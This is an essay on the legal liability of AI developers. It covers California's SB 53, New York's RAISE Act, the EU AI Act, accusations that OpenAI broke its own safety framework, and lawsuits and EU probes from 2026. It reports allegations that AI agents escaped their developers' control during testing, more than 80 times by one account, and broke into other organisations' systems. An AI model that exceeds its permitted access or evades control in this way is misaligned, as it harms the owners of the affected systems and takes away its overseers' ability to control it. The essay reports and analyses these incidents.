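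An AI developer could similarly tell its staff to record "unexpected tool use" instead of "the model broke into another company's server". Under American evidence law, an injured person generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Legislators could protect risk assessments in the same way, but victims would lose what may be their best evidence of what a company knew. A narrower rule could let jurors see the assessment but forbid punitive damages based only on the company having weighed costs against lives.

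### Who must publish a framework and follow it

The new laws on AI developers instead require companies to write their risks down. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so they would break the law if they wrote nothing to avoid legal trouble. According to the law firm O'Melveny, these developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office their assessment of the risks from using models internally.

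| Law | Who must have a framework | Highest penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers that meet the same two tests | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
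| EU AI Act, with penalties for these developers since August 2026 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign the code of practice | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is higher | European Commission |

New York and California define catastrophic risk with the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage, and both definitions include a model that evades the control of its developer or user. According to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) is the source for the fines and also reports that an Illinois law takes effect in 2027. On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

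New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, since a plaintiff's lawyer can't simply request the report from the state. It also means a company answers to officials and not to the people its model may have harmed. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York pass confidential reports to other states through a system financial regulators already use. The company would then answer to more officials, but the public still wouldn't see the reports.

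The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which includes a promise to write and follow a framework. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and has to satisfy the Act in other ways. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would avoid duplicate paperwork, but California would then depend on officials elsewhere to check whether companies did what they had promised.

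For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe, while a single violation in California could cost $1 million. A developer that thought only about fines would never spend $20 million to avoid one Californian violation, but it would spend that much to avoid the European maximum if it thought the chance of paying it was above 1 in 30. Developers also have to consider lawsuits, customers and their own staff, so the fine isn't their only reason to obey the Californian law.

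None of the maximum penalties in the table applies to individual executives. These laws also do not stop a company from writing an undemanding framework. SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it makes their promises binding.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, which The Markup expected to affect California most (*State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). A bipartisan draft House bill from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

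### Accusations under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusations under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), the company admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

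OpenAI wrote that wording, so it shouldn't benefit from the ambiguity. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, and a regulator could interpret safety frameworks the same way. Companies would then have a reason to write clearly, although they might also put less in writing.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assign risk tiers to new models. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

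OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements. That reasonably describes the document's purpose but doesn't explain the missing tiers. If the attorney general proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that companies are free to choose their own rules and the law only requires them to follow those rules. OpenAI could avoid the same accusation next time by removing the tiers.

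### The lawsuits of November 2026

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on older laws. The lawsuit accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a condition that interferes with the rights of the general public. The state had begun its formal investigation in August, and the California Attorney General's Office announced a demand for information at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

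The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's knowledge against it. It alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. California still has to prove these allegations.

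The state can make this argument by pointing to precautions that OpenAI left out, such as monitoring the agents' reasoning during the tests, without assigning a monetary value to anyone's life. OpenAI has since disclosed roughly how much computing power monitoring takes, so a court could at least weigh that burden against the harm.

Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, notes that California's suit treats the public and the owners of the hacked systems as the victims, whereas most other states suing OpenAI have focused on ChatGPT's users. Eight of those states sued on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California is asking for a court order to fix the dangerous practices, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations. If the court counted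 each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the penalties would total $400,000, so the order and the surrender of profits matter far more.

Bonta's office also argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), which resembles the reasoning in Greenman's case about who should bear the cost. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also listed what OpenAI had done since, including technical reports and stronger safeguards. Being singled out may be a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but it is a poor defence, because a company isn't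 excused from responsibility for a harm when others contribute to it too.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court under California's unfair competition law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

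Much of the nonprofits' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic could not have protected itself by omitting that warning.

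These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. A 25 per cent chance of catastrophe would justify almost any precaution under Hand's formula, but a forecast about the whole future of AI doesn't show which precaution a particular company failed to take. The nonprofits say the missing precaution is to stop. A judge may hesitate to order that without a clearer law, especially when the order would bind five companies but not their foreign rivals. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property themselves, though California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to oppose a harmful practice.

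### The European investigations

The European Commission may be the first regulator to apply one of the new AI laws to these incidents. In October its AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

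The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, but some lawyers dispute this. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters presumably meant trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. It is far from clear that the term also covers a test in which agents escape onto the internet without permission. If those lawyers are right, a developer could owe a 3 per cent fine for a badly assessed product and nothing under the Act for a more dangerous model that it was still testing.
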